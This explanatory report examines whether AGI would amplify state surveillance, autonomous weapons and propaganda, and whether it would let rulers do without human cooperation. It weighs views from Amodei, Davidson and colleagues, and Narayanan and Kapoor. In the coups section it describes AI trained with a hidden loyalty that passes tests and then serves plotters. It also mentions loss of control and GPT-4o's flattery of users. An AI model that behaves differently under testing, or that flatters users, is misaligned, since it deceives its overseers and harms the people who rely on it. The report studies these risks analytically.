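# How artificial general intelligence could amplify surveillance, weapons and disinformation

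## The argument and the terms it uses

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all cognitive tasks and can act on its own for long periods. No system is generally accepted as AGI yet. More limited AI already helps governments watch their populations, armies select targets, and propagandists produce disinformation, which is false or misleading content spread to deceive. Some researchers expect AGI to increase each of these harms. A further argument is that the increased harms would worsen one another, so assessing them separately would underestimate the danger.

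An early version of this argument came from public health. *Threats by artificial intelligence to human health and human existence* (McCoy, Federspiel and colleagues, 2023) described three ways misused narrow AI threatens health. It gives some people more power to control and manipulate others, strengthens and dehumanises lethal weapons, and makes human labour obsolete.

BMJ Group's *Doctors and public health experts join calls for halt to AI R&D*, the publisher's release on the article, gives examples of these threats. The article groups propaganda and surveillance under control and manipulation because both rely on software that can sort enormous stores of personal data. It links such software to the subversion of elections in Kenya, the United States and France between 2013 and 2017, and predicts that deepfakes (fabricated images, video or audio of real people) will make matters worse.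 For surveillance, it cites China's Social Credit System and counts at least 75 other countries that are expanding AI surveillance. It also warns about autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. Mounted on small drones, such weapons could be cheap to mass-produce and could kill "at an industrial scale". All this is analysis and opinion, as the release states, and the release gives no figure, for instance, for how many votes the election campaigns moved.

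The authors call the threat from AGI "all encompassing". They define AGI as a self-improving system that could in theory learn and perform every task people do. Much of the threat comes from its connections, since they imagine AGI linked to the internet and, through it, to vehicles, robots, weapons and the digital systems that run societies. Unlike a face-recognition program, which has little more than a camera feed, a system with general ability and all of those links would have the means to watch, persuade and kill. The authors add that such machines could harm or subjugate people "whether deliberately or not", which raises the separate danger of loss of control, where AI systems act against human wishes and people cannot stop or correct them. They wanted a moratorium on developing self-improving AGI.

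Their third harm, the loss of work, matters here only where it affects the others, which it does in at least one way. Large-scale abuse has always needed the cooperation of many clerks, informers, police officers and soldiers, and a state that can replace them no longer has to worry that they will refuse. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, makes the loss of this check central to his account of AI-enabled tyranny.

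### Narrow AI, general-purpose models and AGI

Narrow AI can do only the one kind of task it was built for, such as unlocking a phone when it recognises the owner's face. A general-purpose model is a present-day model that can do many kinds of task but is not generally agreed to be AGI. One example is a chatbot that can draft a letter to a landlord, explain a blood test and repair a spreadsheet.

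AGI has no everyday example, so the nearest comparison is a person. A capable manager asked to open a branch in another city can find the premises, hire the staff and deal with problems that nobody mentioned at the start. An AGI could do all the thinking in that job.

Misuse is harm that people intend, or knowingly risk, when they use an AI system. A fraudster who clones a grandson's voice and calls his grandmother for money is misusing AI. Other writers define misuse more narrowly. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) covers practices that people intend as attacks on the security of individuals, groups or a society. *Artificial General Intelligence and Its Threat to Public Health* (Armitage, 2025) limits AGI misuse to adversaries deliberately deploying it to cause harm. The wider definition suits surveillance and war better because the people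 responsible often believe they are protecting someone. A police chief, for example, may not intend to jail innocent people but still buy a face-matching system knowing that it will send some to jail.

Definitions of AGI differ too, though less than disputes over the term suggest. Google (2025) describes it as AI at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets the standard at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and scores machines from 0% to 100% using the kinds of cognitive test that psychologists give people. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that definitions based on human test batteries leave out autonomous agency and do not settle whether answering well when prompted is enough. This matters here because a system might be able to answer any question from the head of a secret police office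 but be unable to run the office for a week. This report's definition therefore requires the ability to act independently for long periods as well as broad ability.

By that standard, the best models of late 2026 are well past narrow AI but still short of AGI. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that AI systems helped produce a machine-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November, 167 years after the problem was posed. It adds that human researchers still set the agenda and supplied the initial strategies. The same month, OpenAI published *Research acceleration* (2026), a study of how much the company's own research is sped up by coding agents, which are models that program with little supervision. According to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), the agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research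 tasks without help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding jobs involving inference, the running of a trained model.

People in the field call this profile "jagged", and it makes Armitage's classification hard to keep. In 2025 he counted all available AI, including language models, as narrow because it could not carry knowledge from one domain to another and had little or no autonomy. Neither description fits a system that finishes nearly half of a researcher's multi-hour tasks alone. But calling such a system AGI would be premature, and even people with good reason to announce AGI have held back. *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the laboratory's new institute finds today's systems still failing at some basic tasks, with the gaps likely to close soon, and that its co-founder Shane Legg thinks it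 too early to declare AGI. His fellow founder Demis Hassabis expects AGI within two to three years (Kanchwala, 2026, *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*).

### How AI changes a threat

After a workshop at Oxford in 2017, Brundage and 25 co-authors worked out an explanation for why more capable AI would make existing harms bigger. They predicted that, without adequate defences, AI would expand existing threats, introduce new ones and change the typical character of threats.

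Expansion depends on two properties of AI systems. Brundage and colleagues call a system efficient if it can do a task faster or more cheaply than a person, and scalable if more computing power or more copies let it do the task many more times. Face recognition software is both. A police force with a thousand cameras and no software needs people to watch the screens, and it will have too few to watch them all. The watchers are the bottleneck, the scarce input that limits a harm. Once developers have trained the software, the force can run it on many feeds for far less than the watchers' wages. Forces that could never afford watchers can then begin this kind of surveillance, forces that had some can do more of it, and both can monitor people who previously didn't justify an analyst's time.

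AI can change how willing people are to attack, as well as what an attack costs. Someone who kills with an autonomous weapon need not be present or look at the victim. Military drone operators, who still have to watch their targets, frequently develop post-traumatic stress, and Brundage and colleagues infer that more distance could have a large effect on what attackers are prepared to do. The inference is plausible, but it draws on a different case, and nobody had measured the effect. They also attribute only part of the change to AI, noting that the Islamic State's first aerial attacks became possible because hobby drones had become cheap.

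New threats arise when AI does things that people cannot. Most people cannot imitate a stranger's voice convincingly, and no team of pilots could choose a flight path for every drone in a large swarm. AI systems also have weaknesses that attackers can exploit. If one server directs many autonomous weapons, a single attack on that server could turn them all against civilians or their own side.

The change in character is clearest in email fraud. Attackers have had to choose between sending a crude message to millions and researching one victim well enough to write something that person will believe. Tailoring the message, known as spear phishing, works better but takes skilled labour. AI that does the research and writing weakens this trade-off, so attackers can send tailored messages to many people. Brundage and colleagues apply the same reasoning to violence, giving the example of a drone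 swarm that uses face recognition to kill particular people in a crowd. They also expect attacks to become harder to trace.

Little of this argument seems to depend on AGI. Brundage and colleagues looked about five years ahead, left human-level AI mostly outside their scope, and remarked that AI would probably play central roles in security well before it could outperform people at everything. On their account, narrow AI is enough to start the process. Generality could remove the bottlenecks that remain. A narrow face recognition system produces a list of names, but people still have to decide which names matter, read the files, write the reports and plan the arrests. An AGI could take over all of those jobs, though people or robots would still have to make the arrests.

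### Three claims

Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024), in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, made the link to more general systems explicit. They warned that AI could facilitate "automated warfare, customized mass manipulation, and pervasive surveillance", especially in the hands of a few powerful actors. Many such risks, they wrote, "could soon be amplified" as companies develop autonomous AI, which they define as systems that can pursue goals and act in the world. The signatories include some of the best-known researchers in the field, and their agreement carries some weight. It is still a forecast, and it covers only part of the full argument, which contains three claims:

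- Claim A: AGI amplifies each harm. Amplification is an increase in the scale, reach or severity of a harm that already exists without AGI.
- Claim B: the amplified harms compound. They interact in such a way that their total is greater than the sum of what each would do alone.
- Claim C: risk assessments should therefore treat the harms jointly.

More sources make claim A than any other claim. Armitage bases a version of it on the nature of software, because an AGI could think at digital speed, needs no rest and could work alongside vast numbers of its own copies. He applies this to disinformation that turns people away from vaccination and screening, to cyberattacks, and to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. His list of misuses does not include surveillance, but Keep The Future Human, a website on the dangers of advanced AI, warns of systems for mass surveillance and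 manipulation that governments or private interests could use to control a population. Since the lists differ, support for claim A on one harm does not transfer to the others, and each harm needs to be tested separately.

Claim A can also be true while claim B is false. Suppose surveillance, weapons and disinformation each cause 10 units of damage a year and AGI doubles all three. If a police force in one country, a militia in another and a propaganda office in a third each use the technology with no effect on the others, the total rises from 30 to 60 without any harm making another worse. Claim B is true only if the total exceeds 60, which could happen if propagandists use police files to work out whom to target and which lies each person is likely to believe. Interaction could also bring the total below 60, for example if a government that can find and jail every organiser shoots fewer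 demonstrators. Anyone arguing for claim B therefore has to show how one harm feeds another, as the Oxford philosopher Bales (2025) tries to do with a model of interacting harms. Brundage and colleagues do not address this step, since they deliberately set aside second-order effects and runaway conflicts between fast autonomous weapons.

Claim C usually depends on claim B, because if the harms merely add up, adding three competent assessments that each allow for AGI will give the right total. But claim C can also rest on a common cause, a single event that makes several safeguards fail together. Thieves who stole a powerful model and removed its protections could sell it to the police force, the militia and the propaganda office in the same week. Separate assessments might get the average damage from each harm right and still miss the chance of all three harms happening in the same year.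 Bengio and colleagues ask for something close to joint assessment when they call for methods that judge risk in its social setting, "with complex interactions and vulnerabilities". They also describe rigorous assessment of the most advanced systems as an open challenge, so they are proposing a research task and do not estimate how large the interactions are.

Most of the evidence for testing these claims concerns general-purpose models, and inferring from it what AGI could do can go wrong in both directions. If an experiment finds that a chatbot's messages shift readers' opinions, it still leaves open whether a more general system could run a whole campaign, which would include choosing the audience, maintaining thousands of false accounts and changing its approach when the platforms respond. If the experiment finds no shift, the model may have a weakness that the next one will lack, or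 people may be hard to persuade whoever writes the messages. We would learn much about AGI from the result only in the second case.

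## The view that AGI removes the need for human cooperation

Large-scale abuse has always needed human cooperation. The analysts who read intercepted letters, the writers who produce propaganda and the soldiers who fire the shots all have to be paid, and some are disloyal. An analyst may pass a file to a journalist, and a soldier may refuse to fire or defect with the rest of the unit. The strongest argument that AGI removes the need for human cooperation is that it would do the same work without wages and, if it obeyed, without the risk of disloyalty.

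To keep an illegal surveillance programme secret, a ruler has to replace nearly everyone involved with software, but using force requires only enough machines to win without the people who refuse. A secret gets out if one person talks. Suppose each person who knows about the programme has a 1% chance of exposing it in a given year, independently of the others. If 500 people know, the chance that the secret lasts the year is under 1%. Replacing half of them with software raises the chance only to about 8%, but cutting the group to 20 raises it to about 82%. By contrast, a massacre can go ahead even if a tenth of the soldiers stay in barracks, though force fails when many refuse at once.

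### Amodei's four tools

Amodei's essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, published on 26 January 2026, gives one of the most detailed versions of this view. Amodei argues that autocracies depend on people, who "often have limits in how inhumane they are willing to be", and that an autocracy that used AI instead would not face those limits.

The AI in the essay is more capable than a system needs to be to count as AGI. Amodei describes a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", a vast number of copies of a system that outperforms human experts in most fields. An AGI with the abilities of a competent civil servant could do an analyst's job, but it would not necessarily design better drones than every rival country. Some of the dangers Amodei fears could therefore arrive well before others.

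Amodei lists four tools a ruler could use. The first, fully autonomous weapons, would replace soldiers and armed police. He imagines millions or billions of drones, with capable AI controlling them locally and a stronger system coordinating them worldwide. Such a force might defeat any army abroad, and at home it could follow every citizen. He accepts that drones have been key to Ukraine's defence and notes that most drones there are not fully autonomous.

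AI surveillance would replace informers and the analysts who read their reports. Amodei thinks sufficiently powerful AI could probably break into any computer system and understand all the messages it found there. It might then list everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who have never said so. A human secret police could hardly attempt this, though it is unclear whether a state could afford to do it with AI.

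In propaganda, AI would replace both the writers and the local party organiser who knows each family on the street. Amodei points to people who have fallen in love with chatbots, or whose delusions seem to have grown while using them, as signs that current models already have psychological influence. He expects a much more capable system, after years of daily contact with people, could probably persuade many or even most of them to adopt any ideology. This is the least secure of his four predictions, because people who become attached to a chatbot have usually chosen to talk to it, whereas a government would have to change the minds of people who distrust it.

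The last tool is strategic advice from AI, which would take over some of the work of generals, diplomats and ministers. Amodei calls it a "virtual Bismarck", after the Prussian statesman who unified Germany, and expects it to improve the use of the other three tools. Replacing advisers would also help protect a ruler from being overthrown by close supporters, who have toppled more dictators than protesters have and whom drones in the street would not stop.

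A state that used AI for surveillance, persuasion, force and strategic advice would be hard to dislodge. If a strike movement started in a provincial city, the surveillance system could identify the organisers in the first week. Personalised messages could persuade many of their colleagues to stay at home, drones could break up the march that still took place, and the advisory system could work out which small concession would end the matter. If AI did all these jobs, there would be no clerk who might warn the organisers and no police commander who might stall.

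Amodei argues that defences such as rival drones or better cybersecurity would work only with AI of similar strength, which the citizens would not have. Other countries might have it and be able to help, but he fears that the leader in AI could use each generation of systems to build the next and so pull further ahead. Even if several powers stayed level, each could still repress its own population, as the three superstates do in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. He also doubts that nuclear weapons would deter a takeover by surveillance and propaganda, because there might never be a clear moment to threaten their use. His argument is conditional, and he does not estimate how likely the outcome is.

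Amodei ranks the Chinese Communist Party as the most worrying actor, followed by democracies that are competitive in AI, undemocratic countries with large data centres, and AI companies. He includes democracies because their safeguards also depend on people refusing to cooperate with abuses. In the United States, the Posse Comitatus Act restricts the use of the army as a police force, and a president who wanted to break that law would normally need thousands of soldiers to break it too. Amodei worries that AI tools need so few operators, with too few "fingers on the button", that a government could get around such safeguards. He wants democracies to ban domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda outright, but to allow autonomous weapons and strategic AI under close oversight because they have legitimate defensive uses.

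Amodei runs Anthropic, which sells AI, and he admits that it is awkward for him to name AI companies as a threat. Some of his remedies would suit Anthropic commercially, such as stopping chip sales to China and supplying AI to the defence and intelligence services of democracies. The Decoder, a news site that covers AI, reports that critics accuse Anthropic of stoking fear to limit competition, and that others point to its $200 million contract with the Pentagon, with which it later had a dispute. These interests are a good reason to check his claims about China and about how soon powerful AI will arrive. They matter less for the argument about cooperation, which researchers outside the AI companies have worked out in more detail.

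### AI-enabled coups

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, applies the argument to the seizure of power. Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, discusses the paper in the AXRP interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), which begins with how people stage coups without AI. The plotters need some soldiers to act and the rest to stand aside, and afterwards they need officials to keep the country running. The paper describes three ways advanced AI could reduce the need for their cooperation.

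One way a leader could do without human cooperation is to replace people with personally loyal AI, meaning AI that developers have trained to follow the leader's orders even when they conflict with the law. A president could staff a new drone corps with such systems, justify it as a way to save money and soldiers' lives, and later order it to surround the parliament, with no officer in a position to refuse.

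In another version, an AI system's builders give it a hidden loyalty by training it to behave normally during testing and to serve them once it is in use. The paper's example is a military robot that passes its security tests and then takes part in a coup. The plotters might be a few senior people at an AI company, and the head of state would be among the victims. If that company used its current models to help build new ones, the hidden loyalty could pass to later generations.

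The third way is exclusive access to AI capabilities. A small group inside an AI project or a government might be the only people able to use a system with superhuman skill in weapons design, planning, persuasion or hacking. Even without controlling an army at the start, they could use the system to do the work of thousands of experts and build power until a coup became possible. They could also combine this with the hidden route, for instance by using the system to hide a loyalty to themselves in software that the army was about to buy.

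These paths are possible but not necessarily likely. Each also depends on human cooperation, though at an earlier stage. Someone has to approve the drone corps, inspect the robots and decide who may use the most capable model. An ordinary coup can fail because a colonel refuses an order while it is under way. The plotters of an AI-enabled coup would have to get past procurement officers, auditors and engineers, possibly years earlier, and most of them would not know what they were being asked to allow. That ignorance helps the plotters, but the long preparation gives other people more time to discover them.

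### Reinforcing routes to totalitarianism

Martin wrote *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* for the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how to prevent the worst long-term outcomes of new technology. It uses five fictional scenarios in which AI leads to totalitarian rule to show what might happen over decades. Martin scores each scenario from 1 to 10 for plausibility and severity. Plausibility is how likely the scenario is in a world where AI is already used in almost every part of the economy. Severity is how likely the scenario would be to destroy humanity's long-term potential if it happened, with 10 meaning certainty.

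| Scenario | Route to totalitarian rule | Plausibility | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2084 | China gains a large lead in AI, becomes totalitarian and conquers other countries | 2 | 6 |
| Silent Strings | A coalition spreads a totalitarian ideology through trade, propaganda and exported surveillance | 3 | 5 |
| Freedom in Security | Democracies adopt emergency surveillance against terrorism and never end it | 3 | 4 |
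| Let Them Eat Cake | Automation leaves most people without work or any means of resistance | 6 | 4 |
| Authoritarian Pivotal Act | A company secretly builds a superintelligent AI and takes over the world to stop its rivals | 3 | 4 |

The "2084" scenario describes how surveillance, persuasion tools and automation could reinforce one another. Surveillance makes dissent easier to crush. Persuasion tools make propaganda more effective, including on the officials who use them, so the leadership comes to believe its own propaganda and becomes more extreme. Automation brings more of the economy under central control, so popular discontent does less harm to the state. Because the government no longer fears strikes, it has less reason to moderate its surveillance or propaganda.

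"Let Them Eat Cake" is closer to the argument about cooperation, and it does not depend on a tyrant's plan. In it, companies automate most jobs, and governments automate policing, surveillance and the army. Most people then live on a basic income and can neither strike nor threaten the elite by force. In some countries, governments release swarms of autonomous weapons on protesters.

Martin says the scores rest on intuition and judgement rather than rigorous evidence, so the difference between a 2 and a 3 means little, and the reasons behind the scores are more useful. The report calls the overall plausibility of totalitarian scenarios "fairly low" because totalitarian states have been rare and it finds no good evidence that AI would give them an extreme advantage. The least believable step in "2084" is world conquest, which would require China to be confident of winning a nuclear war. The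 report agrees with Amodei that AI could plausibly push an already authoritarian state into totalitarianism at home. "Let Them Eat Cake" gets the highest plausibility score of the five, but it assumes that governments fail to redistribute even a small part of a much larger economy.

### Evidence from soldiers who stopped obeying

All these accounts assume that the people who carry out repression have in practice restrained it. Stephan and Chenoweth's 2008 article *Why Civil Resistance Works* provides some of the best-known data on this. They compiled data on 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006, most of which aimed to overthrow a government, end an occupation or win independence for a territory. They counted a campaign as a success if it achieved its stated goal within two years of ending and had a discernible effect on the outcome. By this standard, 53% of nonviolent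 campaigns and 26% of violent ones succeeded.

They also recorded whether the security forces defected, meaning a large-scale breakdown in which the forces stopped carrying out orders. Individual desertions and defections by civil servants did not count. They then estimated how defections related to success, adjusting for factors such as how democratic the country was and whether foreign states were helping either side. Among 94 nonviolent campaigns, those with defections were, in the article's words, 46 times more likely to succeed. Among 173 violent campaigns, the estimated effect was much smaller and was not statistically significant.

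The figure of 46 is easy to misread because it is a ratio of odds, where odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Suppose, leaving partial successes aside, that a nonviolent campaign has a 10% chance of success without defections, or odds of 1 to 9. Multiplying those odds by 46 gives roughly 5 to 1, or a chance of about 84%. That is still a very large increase, but it is about eightfold rather than 46-fold. The estimate is also likely to be imprecise, since it comes from fewer than 100 campaigns and a model with nine variables. E-IR's *Why Civil Resistance Works*, a review of the book that the two researchers later wrote, gives a smaller figure on a different measure, saying that defections increase the probability of success by 60%.

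Stephan and Chenoweth state that their design cannot establish whether the defections caused the successes, because it does not track the order of events. A general who changes sides when the president is already fleeing counts the same as one whose refusal brought the president down. An economic collapse could also turn both the army and the public against a government, which would link defections to success even if they did not cause it. The dataset also leaves out campaigns that governments crushed at the start. The security forces probably obeyed in those cases, so including them might strengthen the link between defections and success, and would also make obedience look more common.

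*How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?* (Crabtree and Holbein, 2026) reanalysed the book's evidence and gives further reasons for caution. It found that the book misreported some results, and that the book's findings changed under reasonable alternative models and were sensitive to factors the models omitted. The paper mainly disputes the claim that nonviolent campaigns do much better than violent ones, which the argument about AGI does not need. But the estimate for defections comes from the same line of research, and omitted factors plausibly affect it too.

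Protesters also can't count on winning soldiers over by staying peaceful. Stephan and Chenoweth expected nonviolent methods to make defections more likely but found no significant effect. Dahl, Rivera Celestino and Gates (2025), in *Disaggregating Defection*, describe the evidence as "limited and mixed" and attribute part of the confusion to measures that combine different kinds of disloyalty.

East Timor, which Indonesia invaded in 1975, shows how little protection human soldiers may offer. On 12 November 1991, Indonesian troops fired on a peaceful funeral procession in Dili, the capital, and killed more than 200 people. A British filmmaker recorded the massacre, and broadcasters showed the film around the world. The film hurt Indonesia and became a turning point for the independence movement, which eventually won. Indonesia would not have gained any obedience by replacing those troops with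 drones, but a state that could read and block every message might have stopped the film from getting out.

Military defection occurred in only about 52% of successful nonviolent campaigns, so many have also won without it. Stephan and Chenoweth suggest that civilians or officials sometimes changed sides when soldiers did not, as in many of the European revolutions of 1989. An AGI that ran the ministries could protect a government from such defections as well. It would help less against sanctions or an empty treasury.

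Rulers already have ways to make their forces more obedient. Peace Science Digest, which summarises research on conflict, reports a study of countries that divide their security forces into specialised branches. In an average country, moving from minimal to moderate specialisation reduced the likelihood of defection from 76% to 14%. If that estimate is roughly right, human refusal is already a weak check in some autocracies. AGI would change less there than in countries where soldiers are still likely to refuse, which presumably include many democracies.

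The data suggest that governments facing mass nonviolent resistance are in serious trouble once their forces stop obeying. But the data do not show how many governments would have survived if their forces had been unable to disobey.

### The people whom machines still need

The main objection is that machines also depend on people. Drones need factories, spare parts and repair workers, and the AI that directs them needs chips, electricity and cooling. Amodei himself calls chips and chipmaking tools the greatest bottleneck to powerful AI. A ruler who dismisses 100,000 riot police but depends on 3,000 engineers and a foreign chip factory still needs human cooperation. The engineers may even have more power than the police did, because it could take years to replace people who know how to keep a large data centre running, while an army can train a new conscript in a few months.

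People who hold the view have several replies. Someone who repairs a cooling pump is far from the killing and may not know what the computers are doing. Brundage and colleagues suggested that distance makes attackers more willing to kill, and the same could be true of the people who maintain their weapons, though there is no direct evidence for this either. A small workforce is also easier to watch, to pay well and to select for loyalty. Its refusal to work would usually take effect slowly, because drones already built can still fly during a factory strike, whereas the shooting stops at once when soldiers refuse to fire.

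How much the objection matters therefore depends on how long the machines must keep working. A coup may be over in days, so a stockpile could be enough, and a strike by suppliers would probably come too late. This favours the argument of Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar. The lasting tyranny that Amodei and Martin describe would need new chips and drones year after year, and people to make them. AGI alone would not replace those people, because mining copper and welding frames take physical work as well as cognitive ability. Replacing them would also take large numbers of capable robots, which could build and repair one another.

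The argument is incomplete without a count of the people who could stop such a system in the time available, and evidence that a ruler could control them. None of these writers provides that count. When Amodei warns that "one or a handful of people" could operate a drone army, he counts the people who give the orders but not those who keep the machines working. A ruler could shrink the second group by having AGI maintain and supervise more of its own systems, but this would also remove people who might have been able to switch the system off if it stopped obeying the ruler.

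## Views that place the main danger elsewhere

Some researchers think an AGI that stopped obeying its ruler would be more dangerous than anything the ruler might do with it. Others object to the focus on AGI, arguing either that weaker systems can already do serious harm or that slow-moving institutions will limit what even very capable systems can do.

### Narrow AI may be enough

*AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, argues against waiting for AGI. A malicious biologist would need only a model with powerful biological abilities to develop a new weapon, and criminals could carry out damaging cyberattacks with a model that was good at little else. The article also cites GPT-4o, an OpenAI chatbot whose extreme flattery of users may have played a part in several suicides. Because GPT-4o is a general-purpose model, the article's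 claim is really that AI can be dangerous without being AGI.

That claim fits surveillance and weapons well. Software can find a protester's face in a crowd without being able to work out what the protest is about, and a drone can home in on a vehicle without being able to plan a war. Persuasion looks harder, but a specialised system might become good at it too. Its developers could collect feedback from millions of conversations, and what they learned would stay useful because human psychology changes slowly.

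Transformer expects the first society-wide harms to come from systems that are superhuman in one dangerous area and mediocre everywhere else. This is plausible because progress so far has been uneven, even within one occupation, as the mixed record of OpenAI's coding agents shows.

If Transformer is right, AGI is a poor trigger for regulation. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) describes disputes over the concept, including what "intelligence" and "generality" mean. If a law applied only to AGI, police forces could keep buying AI tools without restriction while lawyers argued about the definition. Transformer prefers policy researcher Helen Toner's suggestion to ask about "timelines till things get crazy".

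Generality is also a poor predictor of what a system can do in the world. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a model's autonomy and access to resources depend on the tools, permissions and organisation around it. A mediocre vision model can kill someone if it controls a missile, whereas a brilliant chatbot that can only produce text needs a person to act on what it writes.

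This is a good argument for acting early, but it does not show how much harm AGI would add. Suppose surveillance causes 10 units of damage a year without AI and 30 with narrow AI. Narrow AI is then "enough" to cause serious harm, whether AGI would add very little, raising the figure to 32, or add most of the damage, raising it to 200. Transformer does not try to choose between such possibilities. It accepts that loss of control depends on AGI, and that AGI poses "unique and terrifying risks of its own".

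A stronger version of the view is that narrow AI can already cause most of the possible harm. If cameras and phone records already let a government find everyone it wants to find, a more capable system cannot find many more. Testing this claim requires evidence about the work that narrow systems leave to people. A wrongful arrest after a false face match is a harm from narrow AI and provides little evidence about AGI. An experiment in which a more general system read the files and planned the arrests as well as detectives do would be much more informative.

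### Institutions may set the pace

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that more capable AI will quickly have greater effects. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to change the world. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station. The large gains came when owners redesigned whole factories around production lines and changed how they trained and organised workers.

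Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing AI methods, building products with them, and adopting those products. Each stage can move only so fast, and progress is slowest where mistakes have serious consequences. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar cycle of practice and correction, but this took more than two decades because developers had to keep each round of road testing safe.

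Narayanan and Kapoor say this argument would hold even if progress in AI methods could speed up without limit, so the proof of the Riemann hypothesis does not refute it. In mathematics, a computer can check the answer and a failed attempt harms nobody, but neither is true of policing a city.

Kapoor and Narayanan updated their position with Rishi Bommasani in November 2026. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* calls advanced AI transformative and predicts that its capabilities will keep improving quickly, but still treats human and organisational change as the main bottleneck. The title refers to a chart that plots how seriously people take AI's potential against how seriously they take the obstacles to its effects. Many heads of AI companies take only the potential seriously, as do some of the industry's fiercest critics. Defenders of existing professions and rules tend to take only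 the obstacles seriously. The three researchers want more people to take both seriously.

They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers "unambiguously rejected" the papers that leading AI agents produced. Much secret police work is open-ended in the same way, since there is no easy way to check a prediction that a quiet schoolteacher will organise a strike next year.

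#### Why AGI might not replace officials

In *AI as Social Technology* (2026), the political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi apply similar reasoning to government and challenge the idea that AGI could replace a ruler's officials.

Officials have to choose between goals that cannot be measured on the same scale. During the Second World War, for example, the US War Production Board had to weigh military needs against civilian ones. Software can maximise a target, but someone has to choose the target, and officials at every level keep revising such choices as they work.

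Statistical models also handle typical cases better than unusual ones. An official who faces a case that fits no category may rethink the rule, while software may apply it anyway, with misplaced confidence.

Subordinates can also mislead a machine. China's leaders have judged provincial officials by statistics such as economic growth, and the officials have learned to manipulate the figures. If the leaders relied on a language model's reports instead, officials could fill their files with documents written to make those reports favorable. Bad information can be catastrophic for a country even when its rulers are secure. Under Mao, provincial statistics overstated the harvests, the central government took crops based on those figures, and more than 30 million people starved.

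Farrell and Shalizi make a good case that AI would not give a ruler perfect knowledge or exact obedience. Their argument that a ruler would still need clerks is weaker. People have no formula for weighing tanks against civilian trucks either, and an AGI might manage as imperfectly as they do. A secret police force can also make many mistakes and still frighten people into silence. Their claim that AGI cannot replace bureaucracy refers to any plausible AGI descended from current technology. To a large extent, they are denying that such technology will lead to AI that matches people across nearly all cognitive tasks, which would include handling strange cases. They predict that AI-assisted bureaucracy will be harder to control than either its critics fear or its supporters hope, but they call this a "hesitant bet".

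Research on autocracies points to other limits. In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, Jason Anastasopoulos and Jie Lian note that any system for predicting dissent must set a threshold for calling someone risky. A low threshold catches more opponents but also more innocent people, which can provoke a backlash, while a high one misses real threats. Lian's later article, *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* (2026), adds that even an autocrat who sees everything needs people to act on the information, and they may shirk or disobey. *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* (2026), by Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues, also disputes the assumption that AI favours autocracies over democracies.

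#### Persuasion, misuse and where to put the defences

Narayanan and Kapoor expect that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. This contradicts Amodei's prediction about AI propaganda. They object to experiments in which participants lose nothing by being persuaded, or only a £20 bonus that goes to charity, because such experiments may exaggerate how well AI could persuade a voter with something to lose.

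"AI as Normal Technology" is closer to Amodei's view of surveillance than its title suggests. It lists mass surveillance and support for authoritarian rule among the risks that would matter most if AI is normal technology, because people and organisations would use AI to advance their own interests. It leaves out military AI, which involves secret capabilities and needs separate study, so it gives no reason to worry less about autonomous weapons.

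For misuse in general, they want the main defences "downstream" of the model, at the point where an attack would do its damage. A model that drafts a persuasive email has no information about whether the email will be used to sell shoes or steal passwords. Email filters, secure browsers and staff training can stop the theft whether a person or a model wrote the email. *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, a paper from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, partly disagrees. It argues that limits on what developers build and who can use it will be increasingly justified for some high-risk systems, even though such limits hinder some beneficial uses.

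Downstream defences are also harder to imagine when the attacker is the state. A company can filter fraudulent email, but people rely on courts, legislators and journalists to protect them from an interior ministry, which may have power over all three.

#### Could a state move faster than a company?

Repressive governments might escape the limits that slow companies' adoption of AI. A carmaker loses money when its software causes a crash, but a police force that detains the wrong person may face no penalty, so it has less reason to wait until a system is reliable. A ruler can also order officials to use a new tool, whereas a company has to win customers. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan ask whether regulators could speed up drug testing, since people can sometimes remove bottlenecks. An autocrat might likewise see judges and auditors as bottlenecks to remove.

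Kapoor and Narayanan concede part of this point in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), where they write that an attacker can cause harm without going through slow organisational adoption. Their argument about misuse therefore rests on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more, and they want heavy investment in society's ability to withstand attacks. A surveillance state falls between an attacker and a slow adopter, because it attacks its own citizens but is also a large organisation that has to train staff and connect old databases.

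Governments can readily adopt such tools, as recent events in the United States show. Froude (2026), in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, describes border agents using number-plate readers that can track cars across the country, and immigration officers using an app that maps potential targets for deportation. Agents have also photographed protesters with an app that, according to the Department of Homeland Security, can "determine or verify" who they are.

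Checks on these tools seem to be lagging. Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026), in *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law*, conclude that the Department of Homeland Security and its immigration agency have not met even the Trump administration's minimal transparency standards. Bondank (2026), in *The Law Can't Keep Up with Flock's AI Surveillance*, makes a similar complaint about Flock, whose number-plate network can now track dissenters.

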